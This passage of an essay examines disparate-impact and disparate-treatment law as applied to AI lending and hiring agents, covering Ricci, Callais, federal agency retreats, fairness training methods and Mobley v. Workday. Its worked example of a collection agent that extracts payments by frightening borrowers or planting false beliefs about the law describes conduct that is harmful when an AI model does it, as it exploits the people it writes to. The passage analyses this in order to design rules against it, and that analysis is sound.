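In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a specialist firm $100,000 to write the exams. The firm interviewed serving officers and rode along with them, oversampling minority firefighters so that the exams would not accidentally favour white candidates. On the lieutenant's exam, 58.1 percent of white candidates passed, against 31.6 percent of Black candidates and 20 percent of Hispanic candidates. The Black and Hispanic pass rates were 0.54 and 0.34 times the white rate,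 far below the four-fifths threshold. The city had eight vacancies for lieutenant, and its rules allowed only the ten highest scorers to fill them, all of whom were white.

Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The city threw the results out. A group of white and Hispanic firefighters who had done well then sued, and they won 5–4 at the Supreme Court in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

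Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, distinguished the city's aim from its action. The city wanted to avoid liability for disparate impact, but it rejected the results because the highest scorers were white, which is disparate treatment unless the law supplies an excuse. The firefighters argued that avoiding a disparate impact is never an excuse, or is one only if the employer would actually have broken the law otherwise. The city thought good faith was enough. Kennedy chose a standard between these positions, allowing an employer to take such a step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

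New Haven had no such basis. The gap in pass rates was large enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim, but the exams were clearly related to the job, and the city could not point to an equally valid test with a smaller gap. The city said it could have counted the oral exam for 70 percent of the score instead of 40, which would have brought three Black candidates into consideration. The Supreme Court found no evidence that this weighting was equally valid, and added that changing the formula could well have violated Title VII's separate ban on adjusting test scores by race.

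Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the ruling but thought it only postponed the harder question of whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional. He wrote that Title VII requires race-based action when a disparate-impact violation would otherwise occur. He reasoned that if the Constitution forbids the federal government to discriminate by race, it surely also forbids the government to make employers do so. He anticipated the objection that the statute does not demand quotas, and answered that an employer who designed his hiring practices to produce the same numbers as a quota would still be discriminating intentionally, "just one step up the chain".

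Scalia also suggested that disparate impact might survive as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" disparate treatment, but he doubted that the statute fits this description. A rule meant to find hidden motives should let an employer escape liability by proving that it had none, but the disparate-impact provisions don't include that defence.

### From voting maps to hiring

The Court took up a similar idea in April 2026 in *Louisiana v. Callais*. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act lets voters challenge electoral maps that dilute the votes of a racial minority. Congress amended it in 1982 so that voters could win without proving a discriminatory purpose. After lower courts found that a Louisiana map with one majority-Black district probably diluted Black votes, the state added a second. The Court held that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander because Section 2 had not required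 it. As the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* explains, a state now violates Section 2 only when the evidence supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority had turned the effects test Congress required into a purpose test.

*Callais* did not change employment law. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law means, applied its reasoning to employment about six weeks later. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, concludes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards race-based decisions. On its reading, Title VII reaches only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". This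 changes each step of a claim:

- The worker must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, as opposed to outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The employer then needs to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that many common requirements are job-related.
- The worker must prove that an alternative would cause less disparity and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the worker loses.

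The last requirement shows the reasoning best. A company that rejects a free alternative probably wanted the disparity, whereas one that rejects a costly alternative probably wanted to save money. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, makes the argument more exact:

odds of a forbidden reason after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | forbidden reason) / P(evidence | innocent reason).

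Suppose one employer in ten has a forbidden reason for a practice, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that a disparity appears in 95 percent of the practices adopted for forbidden reasons and 60 percent of the innocent ones. Finding a disparity then raises the probability of a forbidden reason from 10 percent to only 15. If 80 percent of the discriminating employers would refuse a free alternative but only 5 percent of the innocent ones would, a refusal multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the probability to 74 percent. These numbers are invented, but if Heriot is right that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, a disparity alone can't be strong evidence of a forbidden reason.

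This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes high-school diplomas and aptitude tests, which the Court struck down at Duke Power. The office replies that the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, and points out that the company introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. That may well be right about Duke Power, but the Court left the finding of no discriminatory purpose in place and said that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation". The office can perhaps still defend the result in *Griggs*, but it would have to replace the Court's reasoning.

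*Callais* also supports the office less than it might seem to. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination in voting, and that Congress cannot enforce a right by changing it. That limit does not apply to Congress's power over commerce, which is its main basis for regulating private employers. The office still has Scalia's argument that the government may not push other people into discriminating, but the Court has never decided whether disparate-impact law does this.

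The second opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), would govern the lending agent. It notes that the credit statute forbids creditors to "discriminate against" applicants on the basis of race but has no phrase like Title VII's "otherwise adversely affect", which the Court has read to refer to consequences. In 2018 the same office had informally advised that disparate impact was a reasonable reading of the credit statute, but it did not address whether that was the best reading. A footnote to the 2026 opinion adds that a lender discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral trait because it expects the trait to track a protected one. On the 2026 reading, a bank would probably not be liable if its agent had learned in training that postcodes predict default.

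The office also argues that a decision made without considering a protected trait would have been the same if the trait had been different. That is true only if the applicant's postcode stays fixed when her race changes, so the argument depends on one side of the dispute between Justices Gorsuch and Alito in *Bostock*.

### The federal retreat

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. As Banks and colleagues explain, private parties have been unable to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI since 2001, so only agencies could still enforce the rule.

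The federal agencies that oversee lending and hiring have also moved away from disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance is challenging that rule in court in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted a plan in June that prioritizes disparate treatment. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases".

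The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave up its own disparate-impact claims in August. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* adds a statistical objection to the constitutional one. When a lender has no data on race, enforcers estimate it from surnames and addresses, so they must infer the disparity itself before drawing any conclusion from it.

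However, the 1991 Act is still in force because an agency can't repeal a statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind courts, as the National Women's Law Center (2026) stresses. Employers still face private suits and state enforcement (Djuric, 2026, *DOJ concludes disparate-impact liability guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional*). Disparate-impact claims also survive under the Fair Housing Act, where the housing department has decided to leave the doctrine to the courts (Baker Donelson, *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind*). But private plaintiffs seldom have the data to prove a gap, so the retreat probably matters in practice even though the statute hasn't changed.

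State law is now under pressure too. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on discrimination by AI systems that covered differential impact as well as differential treatment, and has since revised it. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers by steering a system's outputs away from what consumers reasonably expect, even to comply with Colorado's revised act. A company might avoid this by truthfully disclosing what its model is designed to do. The National Consumer Law Center's reply, *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, disputes the premise that correcting bias makes a system less accurate.

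Closing a gap in approval rates between two groups can make a lender's decisions less accurate, depending on what causes the gap. If the lender's data describe one group badly, better data can reduce both the errors and the gap. If the groups actually repay at different rates, a lender that is already accurate usually has to give up some accuracy to equalise approvals.

### Intent without a disparity

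If a disparity is only evidence of a forbidden reason, a plaintiff with other evidence of that reason shouldn't need to show a disparity. This is roughly the question in the Montgomery County case on middle-school admissions, which the Supreme Court agreed to hear on 19 October 2026. The appeals court ruled against the parents because Asian American pupils still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied.

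Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, quotes the question in the case, which is whether the parents must show "an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool". Somin, a law professor whose wife represented the parents in a similar Virginia case, thinks this requirement would allow deliberate discrimination against successful minorities. Balingit reports that the parents' lawyers make the same point, arguing that a government could set racial targets, meet them and avoid any inquiry into its intentions. The school system answers that its policy is a "colorblind lottery".

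Suppose that 30 percent of applicants are Asian American and that they win 50 of 100 places under the old policy. The district then rewrites the policy to reduce that number to 35. By the appeals court's measure, the new policy has not harmed them, because their share of places is still larger than their share of applicants, even though they have 15 fewer places than before.

Neither baseline is obviously right. The old policy was not necessarily fair, and whenever admissions rules change, somebody loses a place. But the reasoning in *Manhart* favours the parents, because the law protects individuals, and a pupil who loses her place because of her race is not helped when other Asian American pupils get in. Even if the parents win on this point, they will still have to prove a discriminatory purpose.

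The case is a reminder to auditors of AI systems that a good ratio does not rule out a forbidden reason. A designer might choose inputs to hold down a group that would otherwise have done even better, and the group's approval rate could still look excellent. The evidence of that reason would be in the design records. The Office of Legal Counsel also reads the law as protecting every group, so a white applicant could complain about a model that favours minority candidates. Some audits have found that recent models do this.

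### Replies to the constitutional argument

Scalia and the Office of Legal Counsel both cite Richard Primus, a law professor whose 2003 article *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact: Round Three* concluded that the Constitution does not forbid disparate-impact laws. Primus wrote that such laws might serve to catch hidden intentional discrimination or to break down racial hierarchies that persist without anyone now intending them. The first purpose is easier to defend in court, but he thought that recognising only that one would lose much of the doctrine's point. The office has adopted the first purpose as the only one the law serves.

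In a 2010 article, Primus suggested that the problem in *Ricci* might have been that the city's remedy had visible victims. Particular firefighters had studied for months, passed, and then watched the city discard their results. On that reading, an employer that replaced a bad test before anyone took it would be in a much stronger position.

Banks and colleagues think the Court may well extend *Callais* to other disparate-impact statutes, but they argue that it shouldn't. They distinguish three things: an AI system's outcomes differ by race, the system relies on proxies for race, and a person pays attention to the difference in order to reduce it. Only the third involves a person considering race. A strict rule of colourblindness therefore permits the disparity but puts anyone who tries to correct it at legal risk.

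Their example is an employer that tests a screening model, finds that it selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black ones, and retrains it on reweighted data. Under the reasoning of *Ricci*, a court could treat the retraining as discrimination. An employer that expected this would have a good reason never to run the test, and then nobody would have the statistics that were supposed to reveal hidden motives.

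### Who uses the trait, and when

The bank could use race at four different points. It could measure the approval rates of finished models. It could use those measurements to choose between models that ignore race. It could build the gap into training, for instance by choosing the model that minimises

prediction error + λ × (approval rate of group 1 − approval rate of group 2)²,

where λ sets how much the gap matters. Or it could tell the agent each applicant's race and let it apply different cut-offs. In the first three cases the designer uses race, but the agent never receives it.

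Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova examined the third option in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018). They called such methods disparate learning processes, because training uses the protected trait and the finished model does not. In one of their examples, a company hires by work experience, and the women in the data have less of it on average. A model trained to close the hiring gap without taking sex as an input learns to favour long hair. It helps some long-haired men and rejects some short-haired women whom the original model would have hired.

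The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants. Group 1 has 60 strong applicants, 20 middling and 20 weak, and group 2 has 40 strong, 40 middling and 20 weak. The bank approves only the strong ones, so its approval rates are 60 and 40 percent. It wants to close the gap without refusing anyone it now approves, and for the additional approvals it will consider only middling applicants, 40 percent of whom would repay. Half of the middling applicants in group 1 and three quarters of those in group 2 use a certain shop, which has no bearing on whether they repay.

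| Method | Extra loans, group 1 / group 2 | Approval rates | Expected extra defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs by race | 0 / 20 | 60% / 60% | 12 |
| No race, but the agent can use the shop | 10 / 30 | 70% / 70% | 24 |
| No race and no shop | 20 / 40 | 80% / 80% | 36 |

With separate cut-offs, the bank can give all the extra loans to group 2. An agent that does not know applicants' race also gives some to group 1, which widens the gap again, so it has to approve more people. If it uses the shop, it refuses ten middling applicants in group 2 who are exactly as likely to repay as the thirty it approves. Lipton and colleagues reached the same conclusion more generally, finding that openly using the trait is the best way to reduce a gap while losing as little accuracy as possible. But that is plainly disparate treatment, and Title VII explicitly bans separate cut-offs for employment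 tests.

The table also shows that race can affect the agent's decisions even when it is not an input. The shop was useless for predicting repayment, and became useful only because the training penalty depended on race and the shop carried information about race. In the terms of *Agent Incentives*, the penalty can create a response incentive where there was none.

Lawyers disagree about whether correcting an algorithm counts as affirmative action. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang argued in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that courts would probably treat most methods of correction that way. They suggested justifying corrections as governments have justified preferences in awarding contracts, with evidence of an organisation's own past discrimination and a remedy in proportion to it. Pauline Kim replied in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many of these methods don't classify anyone by race and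 need no such justification. A designer always has to choose the data, the target and the features, so there is no neutral model to correct, and no applicant has a right to the first model the bank trained.

*Ricci* gives Kim some support. The majority wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity, whereas New Haven acted after it had seen the results. Scalia joined that opinion in full, but his remark about discrimination "one step up the chain" fits a designer who trains for equal outcomes fairly well.

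The four uses probably deserve different answers. Measuring the gap should be uncontroversial, because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as evidence and nobody can use a disparity as evidence without measuring it. Choosing the less disparate of two equally good models should also be lawful by the office's own reasoning, because it treats an employer's refusal of an equally effective, less disparate alternative as a sign of intentional discrimination. If accepting the alternative because of its smaller disparity were also intentional discrimination, the employer would be at fault either way. But the office also says that even neutral actions are discriminatory when their purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it doesn't reconcile the two positions.

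Training an agent to reduce the gap in outcomes between racial groups is the hard case. Kim seems right about a bank that corrects errors in its data on one group, since this makes the agent better at its permitted task. Ho and Xiang seem closer to right when penalizing the gap leads the agent to reward people for using a particular shop. An auditor could often distinguish these cases by retraining the agent without data on shop use. If it predicts repayment just as well and only the gap changes, the shop was probably a stand-in for race.

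So a rule-writer could let designers hold data on race for testing, keep it away from the agent, and restrict training methods that teach the agent to reconstruct it. This is an inference from the cases and the experiments, and no court has adopted it. The approach also assumes that design ends before decisions begin. If the bank instructs an agent to keep its own approval gap under a limit and adjust as it makes decisions, the agent has to estimate applicants' race to comply.

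The same conflict arises with the agent's letters, even though they have nothing to do with protected traits. An agent that must keep borrowers' distress below a certain level has to predict which letters will distress them. It would need the same knowledge to frighten them into paying. A separate system could measure distress and report only to the bank, which would avoid teaching the agent what distresses borrowers, but the agent would then be slower to notice that a letter was doing harm.

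## The case that the comparison fails

Both sides in the argument over disparate impact assume that someone made the decision and had a reason for it. With an AI agent, both assumptions may be false. Sceptics of the comparison also doubt that anyone can know what a decision would have been if the applicant's race alone had been different. And they doubt that rule-writers can learn much about unlisted harms from a law with a short list of forbidden grounds. Some of these objections apply only to rules about reasons, so a rule-writer who accepts them can still use rules about outcomes, but others apply to both kinds of rule.

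### Whether an algorithm can intend anything

Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, argue that computer scientists often use legal terms without their legal meaning. Technical papers usually take disparate treatment to mean an algorithm's use of a protected trait, but in court the key question is whether discriminatory intent motivated the accused. Xiang and Raji consider intent an inherently human characteristic, which an algorithm cannot have by itself, and they doubt that disparate treatment applies to the non-human parts of a system.

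If they are right, a court would have to look for intent among the people at the bank. But nobody there chose to use the postcode, so there is nobody to accuse of disparate treatment. Disparate impact avoids this objection because it requires no intent. The objection would apply to disparate impact too on the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, because a disparity can't be evidence of an intent that nobody involved could have had.

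*Manhart* is a partial reply, since the Los Angeles pension scheme was unlawful even though designing it required no hostility toward women. But people did decide to use sex as a factor, so the case shows only that intent does not require hostility.

Another reply is to define intention so that machines can meet the definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume an agent that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might work and a utility to each outcome, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, such an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome.

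In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis wants Rufus dead so that he can inherit, and he doesn't care about Sibella. He would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella, so he intends only Rufus's death. The rough test fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death alone would be reason enough to plant the bomb. He would then have planted it even if it could not affect Rufus, and likewise for Sibella, so the test implies that he intended neither death.

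The full definition therefore considers sets of effects. Let a be the action taken, and a′ any action in a chosen set of alternatives. The agent intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to some set O for which

E[u(a)] ≤ max over a′ of E[u(a′, with O as a would have made it)]

and no smaller part of O satisfies the same condition. In other words, if the agent could have those effects without doing a, some other action would be at least as good.

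In the example of the bank's letters, the reminder brings in $200 and the threat of arrest brings in $260, including $70 gained through fear. If the borrower received the reminder but were as frightened as the threat would make her, the bank would collect $270. That is more than $260, so the agent would no longer have a reason to send the threat, and the definition implies that it intended to affect her fear. By the same definition, it did not intend her to lose sleep, because if she received the reminder and lost as much sleep as the threat would cause, the bank would still collect only $200.

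Testing sets of effects matters if the threat works in two ways. Suppose $35 of the gain comes from fear and $35 from a false belief about the law. If only one of these effects were removed, the threat would still bring in $225, more than the reminder's $200, so a test of one channel at a time would count neither effect as intended. Under the full definition, adding one effect to the reminder raises it to $235, still less than the threat's $260, but adding both raises it to $270, so the agent intends both. A designer who bans several channels should probably test them together.

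The definition is less useful for the postcode because it covers what an agent brings about, and a loan decision can't change anyone's race. Disparate treatment forbids deciding *because of* race, which is closer to the response incentive in *Agent Incentives*. The lending agent also doesn't intend the gap in approval rates, since it would gain just as much from refusing risky applicants if the gap stayed the same whatever it decided. Courts apply a similar test to people's intentions. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans, almost all of them men, because the state had adopted it despite its effect on women, not because of that effect.

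Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention also requires someone to choose which alternatives an action is compared with. They describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who can support five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics, or nothing. He values schools and clinics equally and picks the first programme. If the comparison includes the second programme, the definition implies that he intends to help only the schools, which is absurd. If the only alternative is doing nothing, it implies that he intends to help both. They allow the set of alternatives to vary from case to case, so a bank's lawyers could dispute which alternatives to use.

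The definition also requires the agent's beliefs and utilities, which a designer can specify for a toy agent but not for a language model. The objection from intent therefore seriously weakens disparate treatment as a legal claim against a machine's owner. It weakens an engineer's rule less, because the engineer can forbid the agent to respond to race, or to gain through fear, without using the word "intent".

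### Whether anyone can change only a person's race

A ban on responding to race still relies on a comparison with what would have happened if the applicant's race had been different. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, attacked this comparison in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). The title refers to a television sketch in which the comedian disguises himself as a white man to find out how white people treat each other. She thinks the usual test for discrimination, like the sketch, wrongly treats race as a surface feature that can be changed while the rest of the person stays the same.

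She and the philosopher Lily Hu applied the argument to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). An arrow from sex to choice of department means that sex and the choice are separate things and that the first helps to produce the second. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that sex, as a social category, consists partly of such things as which subjects people expect women to study, so the relation is constitutive rather than causal. Similarly, in chess, the king's lack of an escape is part of what checkmate is rather than a cause of it, so nobody could leave every piece where it stands and change only whether the position is checkmate.

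If this is correct, facts cannot settle the dispute over what to hold fixed in the lending example. If segregation is part of what it means to be Black in an American city, "the same applicant, but white" does not describe any particular person, whether or not the address changes too. Someone has to decide which differences between the groups a lender may fairly act on. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the causal diagram makes this moral judgement look like a measurement.

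The usual reply is that an auditor can change the signals of race instead of the person's race. She can replace the name on an application and observe whether the decision changes, as the MONA researchers did with nationality. That experiment is well defined, but she needs a view of what race is to choose which signals to change. Suppose an applicant graduated from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. If the auditor changes only his name, the application still contains strong evidence that he is Black. If she also changes the college, she may alter a real qualification.

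So the objection weakens the more ambitious rules on reasons, such as counterfactual fairness, and leaves a narrower rule about specified signals standing. Outcome rules mostly escape it. To measure disparate impact, an investigator compares people as they are, and to show that a practice caused the gap she varies the practice, not anyone's race. (She does have to decide who belongs to which group.)

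Kohler-Hausmann and Hu wrote about race and sex, but their objection also seems to apply, by inference, to some of the things an agent might act through, such as certain user beliefs and market prices. Being a conservative consists partly of holding various opinions, so it makes little sense to imagine a user's politics changing while every opinion stays the same. A single belief about when a payment is due is much easier to isolate. A share price is harder to isolate than it looks, because the latest price is what somebody just paid. If a trading agent buys at $10.50, it is incoherent to suppose that the price stayed at $10.

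But a path-specific objective can work even if that supposition doesn't describe a possible world. If an agent already holds 10,000 shares and its purchase lifts the price from $10 to $10.50, an ordinary objective counts a gain of $5,000 on those shares. A path-specific objective values them at $10 whatever the agent does, so it counts no gain and gives the agent no motive to push up the price. The $10 value is an accounting rule, and it works as long as the agent can't influence it. A claim that a lender refused someone because of her race is different because it is meant to state a fact.

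### Short lists and open-ended harms

Political struggle determined which five grounds Title VII names. Sex is among them because Howard Smith, a Virginia congressman who opposed the bill, moved to add it during the House debate. Congress added protection for age in 1967 and expanded protection for disability in 1990, each time after a long campaign. Even listed traits are protected only in some areas of life. Xiang and Raji give the example of Facebook, which let advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity". After lawsuits and federal charges, the company restricted such targeting in ads for housing, jobs and credit, where the law applied, but not in other ads.

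There has been no comparable struggle over how an agent might influence people. If the bank forbids its agent to frighten or mislead borrowers, the agent may find that they pay when it shames them or writes to them late at night. The bank would ban each new method only after it had done harm.

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans harassment in general and lists examples, such as threats of violence and repeated calls meant to annoy, without limiting the ban to them. A court can therefore apply the statute to a method that Congress never imagined. This works because a judge interprets the general ban after the conduct has occurred, which a training process cannot do.

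The bank could also list what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. The lending agent might use only income and repayment history, and be credited only for payments that result from clear information. This is the more promising answer for rules on reasons and means, although it gets harder to apply as the agent reads more free text. MONA goes furthest in this direction, crediting only what an overseer approves in advance.

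Lists are a bigger problem for outcome rules, which need groups to compare. Sandra Wachter, in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), points out that algorithms sort people into groups such as dog owners or sad teenagers, and into others that match no human concept. She thinks these groups deserve protection because their members often cannot control, or even discover, the characteristics that define them. But a regulator can't check every group. Thirty yes-or-no facts about each of a bank's applicants define more than a billion possible groups, far more than the bank has applicants, and some groups will do badly by chance.

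Discrimination law already has difficulty with combinations of protected traits. Xiang and Raji recall that Black women often lost discrimination cases because they could not show that their experience was typical of Black people or of women. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications each from Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and approves 60, 40, 50 and 70 respectively. The approval rate for Black applicants is 0.83 times the rate for white applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule, and the rates for men and women are equal. Yet the rate for Black women is 0.57 times the rate for white women.

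A penalty on side effects needs no list of groups, but only because it ignores who bears the harm.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Discrimination law also depends on holding somebody responsible. When software screens job applicants, its vendor can blame the employer, and the employer can blame the software. The main American test case is *Mobley v. Workday*.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. His résumé includes a finance degree from Morehouse in 1995. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software, and that every one turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that allegedly had the same requirements as the work he was already doing there on contract. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the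 employers. Judge Rita Lin found his first complaint too thin in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

Lin let part of the amended case go ahead that July, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers have delegated to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether it does the work with people or with machine learning. The agent in this legal sense is Workday the company, not its software. A firm that merely sells a spreadsheet is not an agent, even if an employer uses it to filter out everyone over forty by birthdate, because the spreadsheet takes no part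 in deciding whom to hire.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor whose tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor knows this, but the employers don't. Workday's lawyer agreed that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what was happening. Lin concluded that without agency liability, it appeared nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

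She nevertheless dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because he had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' effects, and awareness is not intent. He may ask to revive those claims if he finds better evidence. His disparate-impact claims survived because his many rejections made it plausible that the tools were screening people out for something other than their qualifications. The agency theory therefore fills the gap where a vendor knows what its tool is doing. If nobody knows, as in the example of the lending agent and the postcode, the theory still gives the plaintiff somebody to sue, but there is no intent for a court to find, so only the disparate-impact claim is left.

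In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged forty and over that they could join his age claim. The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that Mobley had adequately alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Whether that system disadvantages older people has the same answer for every applicant, however much weight each employer gave to its recommendations. Workday warned that the group might number in the hundreds of millions. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged it, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. She had not found that such a policy existed, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that this stage sets a low bar.

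The rulings of 2026 mostly favoured the applicants:

- In March, Lin held that the federal age statute allows disparate-impact claims by people applying for jobs as well as by employees. HR Dive reports that she also dismissed some claims under California law and one disability claim, with leave to correct them.
- In June, she let the corrected California claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under California law Workday answers directly for its own part in screening, and its liability doesn't depend on that of its customers. She also allowed a claim that the tools infer illness from signs such as medical leave.
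- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the end of the case, according to Law360.

BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked in September to sue on behalf of classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions. It says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It argues that a court would therefore have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse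 age, because the data contain no ages.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The features may make little difference, but people joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their accounts would probably look alike even if the features mattered. A comparison of all applicants, including those who got interviews, would be far more informative. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

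### Chains of agents

Workday's software at least passes its result to a human recruiter. It is harder to say who is responsible for a decision when the applicant has an agent too. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, paired each of 200 job advertisements with three invented résumés, one strong, one borderline and one weak. They screened the 600 pairs with two procedures, using GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.7. In the first procedure, one model reads both documents and scores the match from the employer's side and the candidate's side, and the application passes if the average is at least 0.75. In the second, a candidate's agent sees only the résumé and an employer's agent sees only the advertisement. The two agents exchange questions and answers, usually over several rounds, and fixed rules turn their changing scores into a decision.

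With GPT-5.5, the two agents passed 39.3 percent of applications and the single model passed 33.3 percent. The agents also rejected six strong applications that the single model had passed, so they weren't simply more lenient. Gao and Jiang then lowered the single model's cut-off until both procedures passed the same number of borderline applications. Over three runs, the single model passed 43 of these applications every time and the two agents passed 36, but only 24 were on both lists. No other cut-off on the single model's average score made the lists match. The results with Claude Opus 4.7 were similar.

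Some of the two agents' choices were also unstable. In three new runs with GPT-5.5, the agents again passed all 24 applications that were on both lists, but only 7 of the 12 that they alone had favoured. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the conversation, because the two procedures also differ in their decision rules and in how much computation they use. It does show that the same model can pass different applicants depending on the procedure in which it is used.

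Gao and Jiang did not study race or sex, and they call their materials unsuitable for claims about disparate impact, but their design suggests a legal problem. Suppose the candidate's agent describes career breaks more apologetically when the candidate is a woman. The employer's agent never sees the résumé and applies the same standard to whatever it is told. An auditor who tested only the employer's agent would find that it did not respond to sex, yet fewer women would get through. *Mobley* would not help a plaintiff against the candidate's agent, because no employer delegated anything to it.

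Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blame makes the difficulty exact. Leaving aside what the alternatives would cost, an agent's blame for an outcome is how much its action raised the probability of that outcome above what the best alternative would have given. Suppose an applicant must get past three screening systems, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of unfairly rejecting her. She fails with probability

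1 − 0.1³ = 0.999.

If one system had been certain to pass her, she would still have failed with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, so each system's blame is only 0.009. If all three had been certain to pass her, she could not have failed, so the group's blame is 0.999. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice the same pattern among fishermen who overfish together, and find it disconcerting. They suggest blaming the group first and then dividing the blame among its members, but leave open how to divide it.

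Bias that arises between agents is a problem for both kinds of rule. A ban on certain reasons can miss it if each agent is checked separately. An outcome rule detects the resulting disparity but may hold someone responsible who can't fix it. The outcome rule handles the problem better, because Title VII lets a court treat a process whose parts can't be separated as a single practice, and an employer can't escape its duties by delegating them. Whoever assembles the chain of agents could be held responsible for the result, which would give them a reason to test the whole chain.

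Outside employment there may be no such statute. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a founder who tells three agents to research a market, build a prototype and prepare an investor pitch. One may breach a website's terms, another may infringe a patent and the third may mislead the investors. The agents are not legal persons, and it is hard to hold the founder liable for what they did on their own. Their behaviour still either complies with the law or breaks it, and Kolt favours designing AI systems to follow the law.

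### Judging afterwards and designing in advance

Designing a rule into an agent is very different from enforcing it in court. A judge hears evidence from both sides about something that has already happened, and can recognise a trick that the legislature did not foresee. The designer of a training objective has to commit to a formula before training, which then searches for whatever scores best under that formula.

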